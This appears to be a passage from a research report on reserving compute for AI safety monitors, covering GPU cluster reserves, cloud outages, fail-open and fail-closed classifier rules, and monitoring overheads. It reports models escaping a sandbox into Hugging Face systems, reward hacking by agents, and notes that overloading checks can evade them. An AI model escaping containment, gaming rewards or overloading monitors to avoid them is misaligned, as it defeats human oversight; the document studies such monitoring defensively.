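| 40 GPUs | 0.9% | 7 hours |
| 80 GPUs | 2.5% | 3½ hours |
| 240 GPUs | 9.1% | just over 1 hour |

*Estimates for Kalos, if evaluations keep 19 GPUs busy on average and arrive in evenly spaced batches of 60. With 240 GPUs, all 60 jobs can start at once on four GPUs each.*

A reserve that leaves under 1 per cent of the cluster idle would guarantee that evaluations run, but the last results of each batch would come hours later. Starting every job at once would leave about ten times as much idle. The square-root rule would have given only 28 GPUs, because it assumes that jobs arrive independently.

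The true load was probably lighter than this. Half of all GPU jobs on Kalos ended within two minutes, which seems inconsistent with evaluations that take an hour on four GPUs. With a lighter load, 40 GPUs would finish a batch sooner and idle more, but they make up only 1.7 per cent of the cluster, so they could never idle more than that share. The trial coordinator would also cut the seven hours to about four if its 1.8-fold gain held for all evaluations.

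Acme already had far more idle capacity than any of these reserves would add. Power readings showed that around 30 per cent of its GPUs were idle. Some of those were presumably assigned to jobs that were loading data or had stalled, so the laboratory could not have used them all for evaluations.

### Machines held for a run that has not started

Holding capacity for a single large training run can leave far more of a cluster idle, though not for long. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Arnold, a scheduler at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Arnold manages a cluster of more than 2,000 machines with eight GPUs each, and one pretraining run there needed over 1,200 machines at once. When Arnold chose machines whose positions in the network suited the run's communication, training was 10.6 per cent faster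 than with ByteDance's earlier system.

A large run needs all its machines at once, so the first ones to come free stand idle until the last is ready. To measure how much capacity this leaves idle, He and colleagues replayed records of real jobs in a simulator. At 18:00 in the simulation, they announced a large run for 22:00, and the scheduler, Arnold, chose and reserved machines for it. At that point, 90 per cent of the cluster's machines had jobs. That share fell below 50 per cent as jobs in the reserved zone ended and few new ones replaced them.

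Arnold limits the loss by letting short jobs into the reserved zone. If there is no room elsewhere, it predicts how long a new job will run and admits it only if it should finish before 22:00. At 20:00, a job predicted to take one hour may enter, but one predicted to take three hours has to wait. Jobs that Arnold may interrupt can start at any time.

The predictions come from a model that He and colleagues trained on past jobs, using details such as the number of GPUs requested and the owner's department. The model sorts jobs into ten-minute bands. Its typical error was 1.6, apparently in bands, which would be about 16 minutes. Without predictions, simulated jobs waited longer and machines stood idle longer.

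In the same simulation, He and colleagues also tried an existing policy that keeps machines free only as far as it can. When the large run arrived, other jobs still held too many machines, and the scheduler could not place it at all. Monitors would face the same problem if their guaranteed capacity went to other jobs whenever the cluster was busy.

If the number of machines with jobs fell steadily over the four hours, holding them idled roughly 13,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2 per cent of what the run would use in a month. The permanent reserve of 40 GPUs on Kalos, though much smaller, would idle slightly more, about 15,000 GPU-hours every month.

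The temporary kind only works when the timing of the work is known in advance. That may be true of evaluations, since developers usually know when the next checkpoint is due and could start clearing GPUs an hour or two before. Nobody knows when an agent will next propose a command that needs checking, so the temporary kind doesn't work for synchronous monitors.

### Allocated, ready and busy

Arnold's figures count machines that have been assigned a job, even if they are doing no useful work. After the scheduler allocates a GPU, the job must still download its software and start up. Even then, it may use only a small part of the chip.

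In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analysed 40 million job records that Alibaba released from a system with more than 100,000 GPUs. Of the jobs that received a machine with enough GPUs, 52.7 per cent never became ready to run. This figure counts jobs, so the share of GPU time wasted could be different. Among training jobs, 92 per cent became ready, compared with only 42 per cent of offline inference jobs, the category that evaluations would probably fall into. To judge whether a reserve works, a developer should therefore count finished evaluations as well as allocated GPUs.

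*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's clusters cited by Zhang and Liao, found that some GPUs sat idle because someone had reserved them. Others lacked matching processors or were in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs. GPUs reserved for oversight work would also need matching processors and a suitable place in the network, or monitors' jobs couldn't use them.

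A GPU can count as busy while most of it is idle, because Nvidia's standard tool reports only how much of the time the GPU is running anything at all. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job using just one of an A100's 108 compute units can show up as 100 per cent utilisation. Acme's records include both this standard measure and the share of compute units at work. Median utilisation was 97 per cent on Seren and 99 per cent on Kalos, but the median share of compute units at work was only about 40 per cent.

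A utilisation figure of 99 per cent may therefore be misleading as evidence that a fleet has no room for monitors. But the unused compute units are not necessarily available. Half of the GPUs on Kalos had more than three quarters of their memory in use, and Hu and colleagues doubted that sharing GPUs between jobs would suit language-model development.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs that a single project used to develop medical language models between December 2024 and March 2025. Jobs on a single machine, which included evaluations and data preparation, were 76.9 per cent of all jobs but took only 1.8 per cent of GPU time, a small share like that on Kalos. Their median GPU utilisation was 23.4 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for jobs on 17 to 32 machines, probably because the small jobs spent much of their time on ordinary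 processors or storage. GPUs reserved for evaluations would therefore look underused even when they all had jobs. Konishi and colleagues conclude that a scheduler has to balance quick responses for the many small jobs against throughput for the few large ones.

### Queues beside idle GPUs

Long queues are poor evidence that a cluster is short of capacity. In autumn 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues measured a 319-GPU research cluster at Princeton University. Over ten days, the median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. Meanwhile, only 29 per cent of the cluster's GPU computing power was in use.

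Each job there had its GPUs to itself, whether it used them or not. Jobs that never used their GPU held 2.8 per cent of the reserved GPU time, more than three times the share that evaluations used on Kalos. Only about a fifth of users' estimates of how long their jobs would take were within a factor of two, which made it hard for the scheduler to fit short jobs into gaps. Most jobs came from chemistry and other sciences, so the waits are weak evidence of how long jobs would wait at an AI company. But they show that a cluster can shorten its queue without adding GPUs.

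Fixed quotas can lengthen waits and leave more capacity idle. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined one week on a university cluster with 219 GPUs, split among 12 groups with monthly quotas. Groups tended to submit many jobs at once during the day, which used up their quotas and made their other jobs wait even if GPUs elsewhere were idle. Between these bursts, the groups' dedicated capacity sat idle. Short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than they typically ran, while average use of the GPUs' computing power was 19.8 per cent.

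Wang and colleagues then built a scheduler that lends out unused quota and interrupts the borrowing jobs when the owner needs it back. It also lets some jobs share a GPU and runs short jobs earlier. In simulations with records of about 27,000 jobs, average utilisation reached 71 per cent and the average wait was 46 per cent shorter than under the best comparable scheduler. On a real cluster of 16 GPUs, it met the service targets of users with guaranteed quotas 93 per cent of the time. An evaluation could tolerate missed targets 7 per cent of the time, but a synchronous monitor would need a much stronger guarantee.

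Waits were far shorter at Alibaba, although 83 per cent of the jobs that Zhang and Liao sampled had low priority. More than half started without a scheduling delay, and nine in ten were placed within four minutes. The records cover only jobs that got a machine, so they may understate the waits. A pool of more than 100,000 GPUs also has a free GPU much more often than a pool of 219, as queueing theory predicts.

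Runway, a company that makes AI video models, reports that utilisation of its own clusters rose by more than 20 percentage points when it combined guaranteed quotas with borrowing and preemption, and that teams kept their guarantees (Kafonek and Dorsey, *No Idle GPUs*, 2026). Runway's *Borrowing the Night* (2026) describes a similar exchange between customers and researchers. Customer traffic peaks during North American working hours, so the company moves GPUs to research at night and returns them before morning. It found that this shortened queues throughout the day.

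Evaluations that borrow the monitors' idle accelerators would also run mostly at night, because the monitors' workload rises and falls with customer traffic. Based on the estimates for Kalos, a batch that needs seven hours on 40 GPUs would finish by the next morning.

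## What happens to monitoring when shared systems are overloaded

Records from AI clusters mostly cover ordinary weeks, when a shortage means a longer queue. Overloads that disable a whole system are much rarer. The best accounts of them come from large cloud companies, which publish reports on their worst outages. The monitoring in these reports measures traffic, errors and the health of machines rather than what an AI model does, but it depends on networks, login systems and computers in much the same way as a safety monitor. The reports are good evidence of how monitoring can fail but not of how often it fails, because companies choose which outages to describe at length.

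### Diagnostic tools on a congested network

On 2 June 2019, a network failure disrupted Google's services in several parts of the United States for more than four hours. Google Cloud (2019) traced it to routine maintenance. At 11:45, a program that prepares machines for maintenance made a list of software to stop at one site. Because of a bug, the list also included software at other sites, including the programs that control Google's network. Staff had wrongly configured those programs to stop during maintenance. The network ran on its last settings for a few minutes, as designed. Then several sites lost their connections to one another, and traffic crowded onto the remaining links.

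Engineers knew of the failure within two minutes but took until 13:01 to find the cause. Their debugging tools failed because they shared the congested network with all the other traffic. They fell back on emergency plans, which included travelling to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less critical traffic, but these also took time. Full service returned at 16:10. The monitoring statistics from those hours were inconsistent, so Google could only estimate how much data one service had lost.

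AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a similar failure even though it had separated its monitoring from customers' traffic. It runs monitoring, authorisation and other basic services on an internal network and customers' programs on a main network, and a set of devices connects the two. According to AWS (2021), an automatic expansion of one service on 7 December 2021 caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once, which overwhelmed those devices. Messages arrived late or not at all, so the programs tried again, and the retries kept the devices overloaded. The programs should have waited longer between attempts, but a fault that nobody had noticed for years prevented them from doing so.

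Operators immediately lost their live monitoring data and had to work from logs. There they found errors in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Two hours after the surge began, they had moved DNS traffic to other routes. The congestion eased but didn't end, and the monitoring data was still missing. Repairs were slow because the tools for installing software changes also ran on the internal network. The devices took almost seven hours to recover fully.

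The shortage occurred where the separate network connected to the shared one. A safety monitor with its own accelerators has a similar connection, because some service must pass each agent's commands to it. If that service is overloaded, the accelerators sit idle while checks wait to reach them.

A shortage of computing capacity also interrupted monitoring in August 2026, when customers of Grafana Cloud lost access to some of the dashboards it hosts, which show how a company's systems are running. The cloud provider had no compute capacity left in the region, according to Grafana Cloud's *Some Grafana Instances Unavailable* (2026). Grafana Cloud moved the dashboards to other capacity and restored service after at least four and a half hours.

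### Dependencies that nobody had noticed

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook entered a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected every link. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because this normally indicates a fault in their own connection. This time they all lost contact at once and withdrew. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, although the DNS servers still worked.

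Facebook also had a separate "out-of-band" network for emergency access, but it was down too, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers use in an outage. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, which are hard to enter and whose equipment is hard to modify even with physical access.

Facebook's tools failed because of a hidden shared dependency, not competition for capacity. A hidden shared dependency is something that two supposedly independent systems both need and that nobody notices until it fails. Reserved accelerators don't protect a safety monitor from this kind of failure. The monitor may rely on the same login service, name system or database as the agents it checks, and it stops when that shared service stops.

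During an outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which relays and screens web traffic for many sites, most customers could not log in to the dashboard that controls their sites. The login page depended on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots, and Turnstile was down too (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A month later, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan, reported that the company's security controls had also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

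A company that buys monitoring from another company can have the same problem. On 4 September 2026, an incident at a cloud provider disrupted dashboards in the central United States, according to Grafana Cloud's *US Central Region Instability* (2026). A customer running its programs on the same provider could have lost them and its dashboards at the same time.

Switching systems off on purpose is the practical way to find hidden dependencies. Facebook regularly ran drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credits the drills with helping it restart safely. However, it had never simulated losing its entire backbone. An AI developer could cut a monitor off from other systems one at a time and check whether it can still receive commands, return verdicts and pause an agent.

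### When monitoring causes the overload

Monitoring also uses computing capacity, and it can overload the system it monitors. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a program on its clusters to collect more detailed measurements of how they were running. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that every machine then began sending resource-intensive queries to its cluster's control plane, the software that manages the cluster. The largest clusters had thousands of machines, and most of their control planes collapsed. The programs that answer users can mostly run without a control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's addresses. Stored copies of the addresses kept these programs working at first, but the copies expired over about 20 minutes. This delay let the installation spread further before the damage became visible. All of OpenAI's services then failed or slowed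 down badly.

Before the installation, OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the new program would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane. Testing had shown no problem because the test cluster was too small.

Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They needed the control plane to remove the program, but it was too overloaded for them to access. They reduced the size of clusters, blocked new queries and added control-plane servers until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. A safety monitor could have the same problem if it detects a dangerous agent within seconds but has to send the command to pause the agent through an overloaded control plane. Capacity reserved for the monitor should therefore include a protected route for that command.

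In Cloudflare's outage, debugging systems automatically added information to every error. There were so many errors that this used a lot of processor time and slowed the traffic still getting through. Cloudflare plans to limit how much capacity error reports can use. Safety monitors need an upper limit on capacity for the same reason, as well as a guaranteed minimum.

A monitor can also do damage by acting on late results. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 in which a system that tests servers took working ones out of service. An earlier fault had delayed the network settings of new machines. The system tested these machines before their settings arrived, so the results kept switching between failure and success. The switching created more work for the testing system, which fell behind. The delays then triggered an automatic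 rule that moves traffic away from an entire site, and some customers had too few servers left. Engineers turned the rule off nearly three hours after noticing the problem, and the healthy servers returned to service. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity the rule can remove. A developer whose monitor pauses agents when checks are late might want a similar limit on how many it can pause, though some agents would then continue unchecked.

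In the same outage, after AWS had repaired the original fault, the system that manages its physical servers had to renew contact with all of them. There were so many servers that each renewal expired before the system could finish it and then went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines to clear their queues.

Safety checks with a time limit can collapse in the same way. Suppose the earlier accelerator handles twenty checks a minute while forty arrive, and each verdict is useless after one minute. A minute into the overload, a new check has to wait a full minute. If the accelerator keeps working through the queue in order, it stays fully busy but every later verdict comes too late to prevent anything. If it discards checks that can no longer finish in time, it still delivers twenty useful verdicts a minute.

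### What a reserve would have had to cover

| Outage | What failed | Could reserved capacity have kept the tools usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2019 | Congested network | Yes, with reserved bandwidth |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Backbone, DNS and emergency access | No |
| AWS, December 2021 | Overloaded devices between two networks | Yes, with reserved capacity on those devices |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Overloaded control plane | Yes, with reserved access to the control plane |
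| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Login page that needed a failed product | No |
| Grafana Cloud, August 2026 | No computers left at the provider | Yes, if the provider honoured the reservation |

*Judgements based on the operators' own accounts.*

Four of these six outages involved a shortage, but only Grafana Cloud's was a shortage of computers. In the other three, the tools lacked bandwidth, capacity on a connecting device or access to a control plane. Six well-known outages are too few to estimate how common each kind is, but they suggest that a developer who guarantees a number of accelerators for monitors prevents only one kind of shortage.

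### Priority on public telephone lines

Urgent traffic can get through a shortage without equipment of its own. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives calls from US officials and emergency staff priority on ordinary telephone lines when the public network is congested. The caller dials a special number and enters a PIN to mark the call as urgent. If every line on a route is busy, the call can wait for the next free line or take another route, whereas an ordinary caller would hear a busy signal. In its traditional form, GETS doesn't cut off calls in progress.

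A rough calculation shows why priority queuing works. Suppose a route has 100 lines, calls last three minutes on average, and people attempt ten times as many calls as the lines can carry. About 90 per cent of ordinary attempts fail. But a line comes free every 1.8 seconds on average, so a priority call at the head of the queue waits about two seconds. Separate lines would hardly shorten that wait and would stand idle between emergencies.

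Safety checks could get through in the same way on accelerators that serve customers' short requests, if few other jobs have the same priority. The telephone companies also set up the priority before an emergency, whereas Google's engineers had to rearrange theirs during the 2019 outage. But GETS calls use the same cables, exchanges and power supplies as other calls, so priority can't help when those fail.

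### When no verdict arrives

When a check can't finish in time, Microsoft's product lets the request through (fails open), while Anthropic's mostly stops the action (fails closed).

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service sells access to AI models and runs prompts and answers through classifiers that check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If this filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this behavior in October 2024, and its *Content filtering overview* still did in April 2026. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results. Microsoft advises customers to check for this message. An application that ignores it will show users unfiltered text. To fail closed, an application can withhold any answer that carries the message, although this is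 difficult if it displays the answer while the model is still writing.

When Anthropic's server checks an action in Claude Code's auto mode but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. In other cases, the outcome depends on the cause of the failure.

| What goes wrong | User present | No user present |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier overloaded, too slow or unreachable | Action doesn't run, agent may retry | The same |
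| Ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server | Agent stops with a warning | Run ends with an error |
| Conversation too long for Claude Code's own classifier request | User decides | Action doesn't run |
| Auto mode unavailable when the session starts | User approves actions | Actions that need approval don't run |
| Classifier unavailable for the final review of delegated work | Report goes through with a note to verify the work | The same |

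*How Claude Code handles missing verdicts, simplified from Anthropic's documentation.*

Anthropic's *Error reference* from May 2026 says that Claude Code usually retries on its own after a few seconds during a temporary overload, so it doesn't ask the user to decide. Retrying can't shorten a conversation that is too long, so in that case Claude Code asks the user. Asking only when retrying can't help limits the number of prompts in a busy hour, when users would be tempted to approve everything.

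The last row of the table is an exception. There the system fails open with a warning, so the agent that delegated the work still receives the report. The individual actions have gone through their usual checks, but a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps could go undetected.

Claude Code's classifier can also run short of capacity while the agent has enough. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, and Claude Code by default sends classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent runs on. If Sonnet is overloaded, an agent running on Opus could keep proposing commands but get no verdicts on them.

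Some services let customers choose whether requests go through when they can't be checked. Google's Endpoints, which manages access to customers' own programs, has a setting, off by default, that lets requests through when it can't reach the service that checks them. After the 2019 outage, requests to newly created services failed unless customers had turned this setting on, and Google Cloud recommended it to many of them as a workaround.

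Cloudflare's bot check failed in two different ways during an outage because the company hadn't planned for it to fail. The check uses a machine-learning model to give each web request a score that indicates whether it comes from a bot. The model's list of inputs normally has about 60 entries, but a database change produced a list with more than 200, which exceeded the software's limit. Cloudflare's newer software crashed and returned error pages. Its older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Sites on the older software that block bots by score would have turned away many real visitors, while those that don't use the score were unaffected.

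A safety monitor that returns a number could cause the same confusion. If the system records a check that didn't complete as zero, it fails open when zero means safe and fails closed when zero means dangerous, and the developer may not know which will happen until the first overload.

### Users or safety

The rule for what happens when a monitor can't keep up determines whether a shortage delays users or lets more harmful actions through. Cloudflare concluded that its software should have failed open when its bot check broke, letting traffic pass with a default score, because customers would hardly have noticed. An unwanted bot does little damage, while blocking all traffic takes thousands of sites offline.

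Whether the same reasoning applies to AI agents depends on how much harm an unchecked action can do. If the monitor again falls behind by twenty checks a minute, 1,200 actions an hour go without a verdict. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that the monitor catches 83 per cent of the dangerous ones, the rate Anthropic measured for its full classifier on 52 real cases. If the system fails open, about one extra dangerous action gets through every ten such hours. If it fails closed, it holds up all 1,200 actions each hour. If each delay costs a user one dollar's worth of time, failing open is cheaper as long as a dangerous action does less than about $12,000 of damage on average. The damage could range from far less than that, for a rude answer in a chat, to far more, for the deletion of a company's database.

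This calculation assumes that dangerous actions are no more common during a shortage than at other times. A system that fails open also gives anyone who wants to avoid its checks a reason to overload them.

Failing closed is easiest to justify when an action is irreversible. It also gives the developer a reason to fix the shortage, whereas a system that fails open seems to work as usual unless someone counts the missing verdicts.

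But a check that fails closed too often may protect nobody, because people find ways around it. During the outage, some Cloudflare customers moved their sites off the service to stay online. Security experts warned that this may have exposed those sites to attacks Cloudflare normally blocks (Krebs on Security, 2025). Users of coding agents also avoid checks that interrupt them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Those users were reacting to routine prompts, not to outages, but repeated denials from an overloaded classifier would probably have a similar effect.

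A developer can make failing closed less disruptive by limiting it to actions that need a check. In Claude Code, actions allowed by fixed rules still run during an outage, and only the riskier ones wait. A developer could similarly fail open for actions that are easy to reverse and fail closed for the rest.

A shortage only delays an asynchronous monitor's reviews. During its October 2025 outage, AWS restricted asynchronous jobs in its Lambda service to keep capacity for synchronous ones, and it cleared the backlog about seven hours after the Lambda shortage began. A developer who gave synchronous monitors priority in the same way would keep users' agents running, but reviews of whole sessions would fall hours behind. During that time, the developer could restrict agents' permissions, for example by withdrawing their access to a company's servers. It should also keep a complete record of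 their actions so that the monitor can catch up later. An outage can leave gaps in such a record, as in 2021, when AWS failed to capture a small amount of monitoring data.

Neither failure rule applies if the system doesn't detect that a check has failed. AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account check if that check returned an error. In October 2025 the check returned wrong answers instead of errors, so the site acted on them and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. If a shortage of computing capacity moves a safety monitor to a smaller model, any wrong verdicts it returns would also fail to trigger a failure rule.

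## How much compute AI developers spend on monitoring, and what a reserve would add

A reserve for monitors is computing capacity beyond what they use on an ordinary day, so its cost depends on their ordinary use. Few figures on that use are public. OpenAI has published the most, in the weeks after an incident in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code.

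### From detectors to people

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system as of August. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing capacity as a case escalates. The investigators check the agent's commands, any available reasoning and its full sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages people on the safety, security and research teams. In October, OpenAI listed three automated stages between the detectors and the people: a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

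OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Next Web's account treats these two periods as one, but they can run one after the other. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run can continue for about an hour after the system surfaces it.

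Most of this is therefore asynchronous monitoring, and a shortage of accelerators would lengthen the first half-hour. That delay might not appear in the figures, because OpenAI doesn't specify when it starts measuring the time. If activity counts as surfaced only once a first reviewer has read it, the time it spent in that reviewer's queue isn't counted toward the target.

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It did not monitor some other runs that used tools. It now requires the new system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August it decided that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the requirement to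 everything Astra does with tools.

### Twenty per cent of what

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored (running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it). For every 1,000 accelerators that run monitored models, about 200 more do the monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That is wrong because the 200 are a sixth of the combined 1,200, and because most of the accelerators a company owns may not be running monitored models.

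Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators and monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used by the models it covers. If 1,000 accelerators run monitored models, monitoring takes 2 per cent of the fleet, and if 4,000 do, it takes 8 per cent. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to its own. In a reinforcement learning run, only part of the compute goes to inference, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. The rest goes to adjusting the model based on the results. If the attempts use half of the run's compute, monitoring adds 10 per cent to the total.

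A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) put safety reasoning at up to 16 per cent of total compute in some recent launches. Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it, does this work. If "total" means all the computing behind the launched product, including the checks, then 16 per cent of the total adds 19 per cent to the computing used for everything else (16 divided by 84). That is close to the August figure of 20 per cent, but probably by coincidence, because the 16 per cent is the highest value from launches of customer products and the 20 per cent is a current estimate for internal research.

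OpenAI often launches a new product with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Monitors may therefore need the most capacity in the weeks after a launch, when customer traffic is also hardest to predict.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. The company reported that the first version, in early 2025, added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. A later version added about 1 per cent. It uses a detector that needs little compute to check the model's internal activity and decide which exchanges a larger classifier should read.

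| Figure | What does the checking | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% (OpenAI, 2026) | Detectors and investigators for internal research | Inference compute being monitored |
| Up to 16% (OpenAI, 2025) | Safety Reasoner, in some launches | Total compute |
| 23.7%, later about 1% (Anthropic) | Constitutional Classifiers | Compute to run the guarded model |

*Published overheads and their denominators.*

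A classifier that looks for a few kinds of weapon in a conversation does much less than an investigator that reads hours of an agent's work, so the table does not show that Anthropic monitors twenty times as efficiently as OpenAI. The percentage also depends on the model being checked. A classifier that adds 20 per cent to the compute needed to run a small model adds only 2 per cent for a model that needs ten times as much, although the classifier does the same work and needs the same accelerators. The number of accelerators matters more than the percentage for planning a reserve.

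### A detector without a queue

Detectors that read a model's internal activity need little compute because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number in one such list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the activations resemble a pattern the developer is looking for. With a list of 10,000 numbers, this takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to process that token, so a thousand probes would add about 0.01 per cent.

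Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, where a model collects the reward for a task without doing what the developer intended, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire built the probes by comparing a model's average activations on different sets of simple, artificial code examples. The company says they work well on data beyond those examples and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. It calls the alternative, using a second language model to judge each output, slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in these conclusions.

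A probe runs on the same accelerator as the model and in the same step. If the accelerator is overloaded, they slow down together and every token still gets a score, so the probe needs no reserved compute. It can still fail if a developer leaves it off some servers or if it misses behaviour that nobody trained it to find.

A score also doesn't settle anything. Another model or a person has to find out whether a run that looks like cheating really is, and that takes separate capacity with its own queue. If the probes decide what gets investigated, the overhead is roughly

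overhead = share of sessions flagged × compute per investigation ÷ compute per session

If the probes flag 2 per cent of sessions and an investigation takes ten times as much compute as the session, monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used for sessions. If the flag rate doubles to 4 per cent, monitoring adds 40 per cent, even if traffic stays the same.

A first stage that uses little compute saves capacity only when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. On such traffic, a perfect detector would flag at least half of all sessions. If investigating a session took ten times as much compute as running it, monitoring would need at least five times as much compute as the work it monitors. A developer would then have to investigate only a sample, or only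 the worst cases, until it had fixed whatever was causing the reward hacking.

### When flags cluster

Flags tend to come in groups because the same cause can affect many sessions. If a training task has a broken grader, agents have the same incentive to exploit it in every run. The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents, according to Goodfire. False alarms cluster too, because a harmless new tool that looks suspicious once will look suspicious every time an agent uses it.

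Reviewers need a much larger margin when flags arrive in groups. Suppose investigations keep an average of 200 accelerators busy, with one investigation on each. If flags arrive independently, the square-root rule with b = 2 gives 228 accelerators. If they arrive in groups of fifty, and investigation lengths are exponential as before, the standard deviation of the load rises from 14 to about 71, and the same margin of two standard deviations gives 343. A burst of flags can also coincide with a busy period for the models.

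Investigating an incident can raise demand much further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated what happened at Hugging Face. It had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR used AI models to read this material and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity. Its limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The analysis used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits.

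A tenfold higher limit doesn't mean METR used ten times as much compute on average. But the case shows that outside investigators may depend on capacity that only the developer can grant, at a time when the developer is busy with the same incident. Goodfire mentions a larger investigation at Anthropic, which covered 481 million transcripts. If each were only 2,000 tokens long, reading them all once at METR's final limit would take about 40 hours.

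More accelerators don't help with the last stage, human review. Suppose ten responders are on duty, forty serious alerts arrive at once, and each alert takes one responder the full half-hour to assess. The responders finish ten, and the other thirty reach the limit unread. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should then pause those thirty activities, so a shortage of responders makes the system fail closed. However, the rule relies on staff to pause the activities, so the ten responders would have to remember to do this while busy with other alerts.

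Too many alerts can also make people less careful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automatic classifier in Claude Code caught 89 per cent, according to Anthropic. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A long run of false alarms would probably make trained responders who answer a page less careful too, though they will surely do better than testers who click through prompts.

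### Holding 250 accelerators for an average load of 200

In the earlier example, 1,000 accelerators running monitored inference need another 200 for monitoring on average. Holding exactly 200 would leave no margin for peaks. If the developer holds 250, an average of 50 are idle, or 4 per cent of the total of 1,250. How many it should hold beyond the average of 200 depends on the peak it wants to cover.

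| Monitoring accelerators held | Highest load covered | Idle on average | Idle share of all accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 times the average | 50 | 4% |
| 300 | 1.5 times | 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 2 times | 200 | 14% |
| 600 | 3 times | 400 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 10 times | 1,800 | 60% |

*Reserves for 1,000 accelerators of monitored inference, with an average monitoring load of 200.*

These shares are measured against the compute used for the monitored inference and its monitors. The 50 idle accelerators would be 0.5 per cent of a company's fleet of 10,000. Even so, a reserve for a tenfold surge would be unreasonable, because an investigation after an incident can take days, which gives the developer time to free capacity by stopping other work.

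Shorter surges are harder to plan for. Suppose that 50 of the 200 accelerators do work that scales with traffic, such as a first reading of each session, and 150 are used to investigate flags. If the number of flags doubles while traffic stays the same, the load rises to 350 accelerators. A developer that has 250 is short by 100, so its backlog grows by 100 accelerator-minutes every minute. After 75 minutes the backlog is 7,500 accelerator-minutes, and a new case waits half an hour before work on it begins. Once the flags return to normal, only 50 accelerators are free to clear the backlog, which takes two and a half hours.

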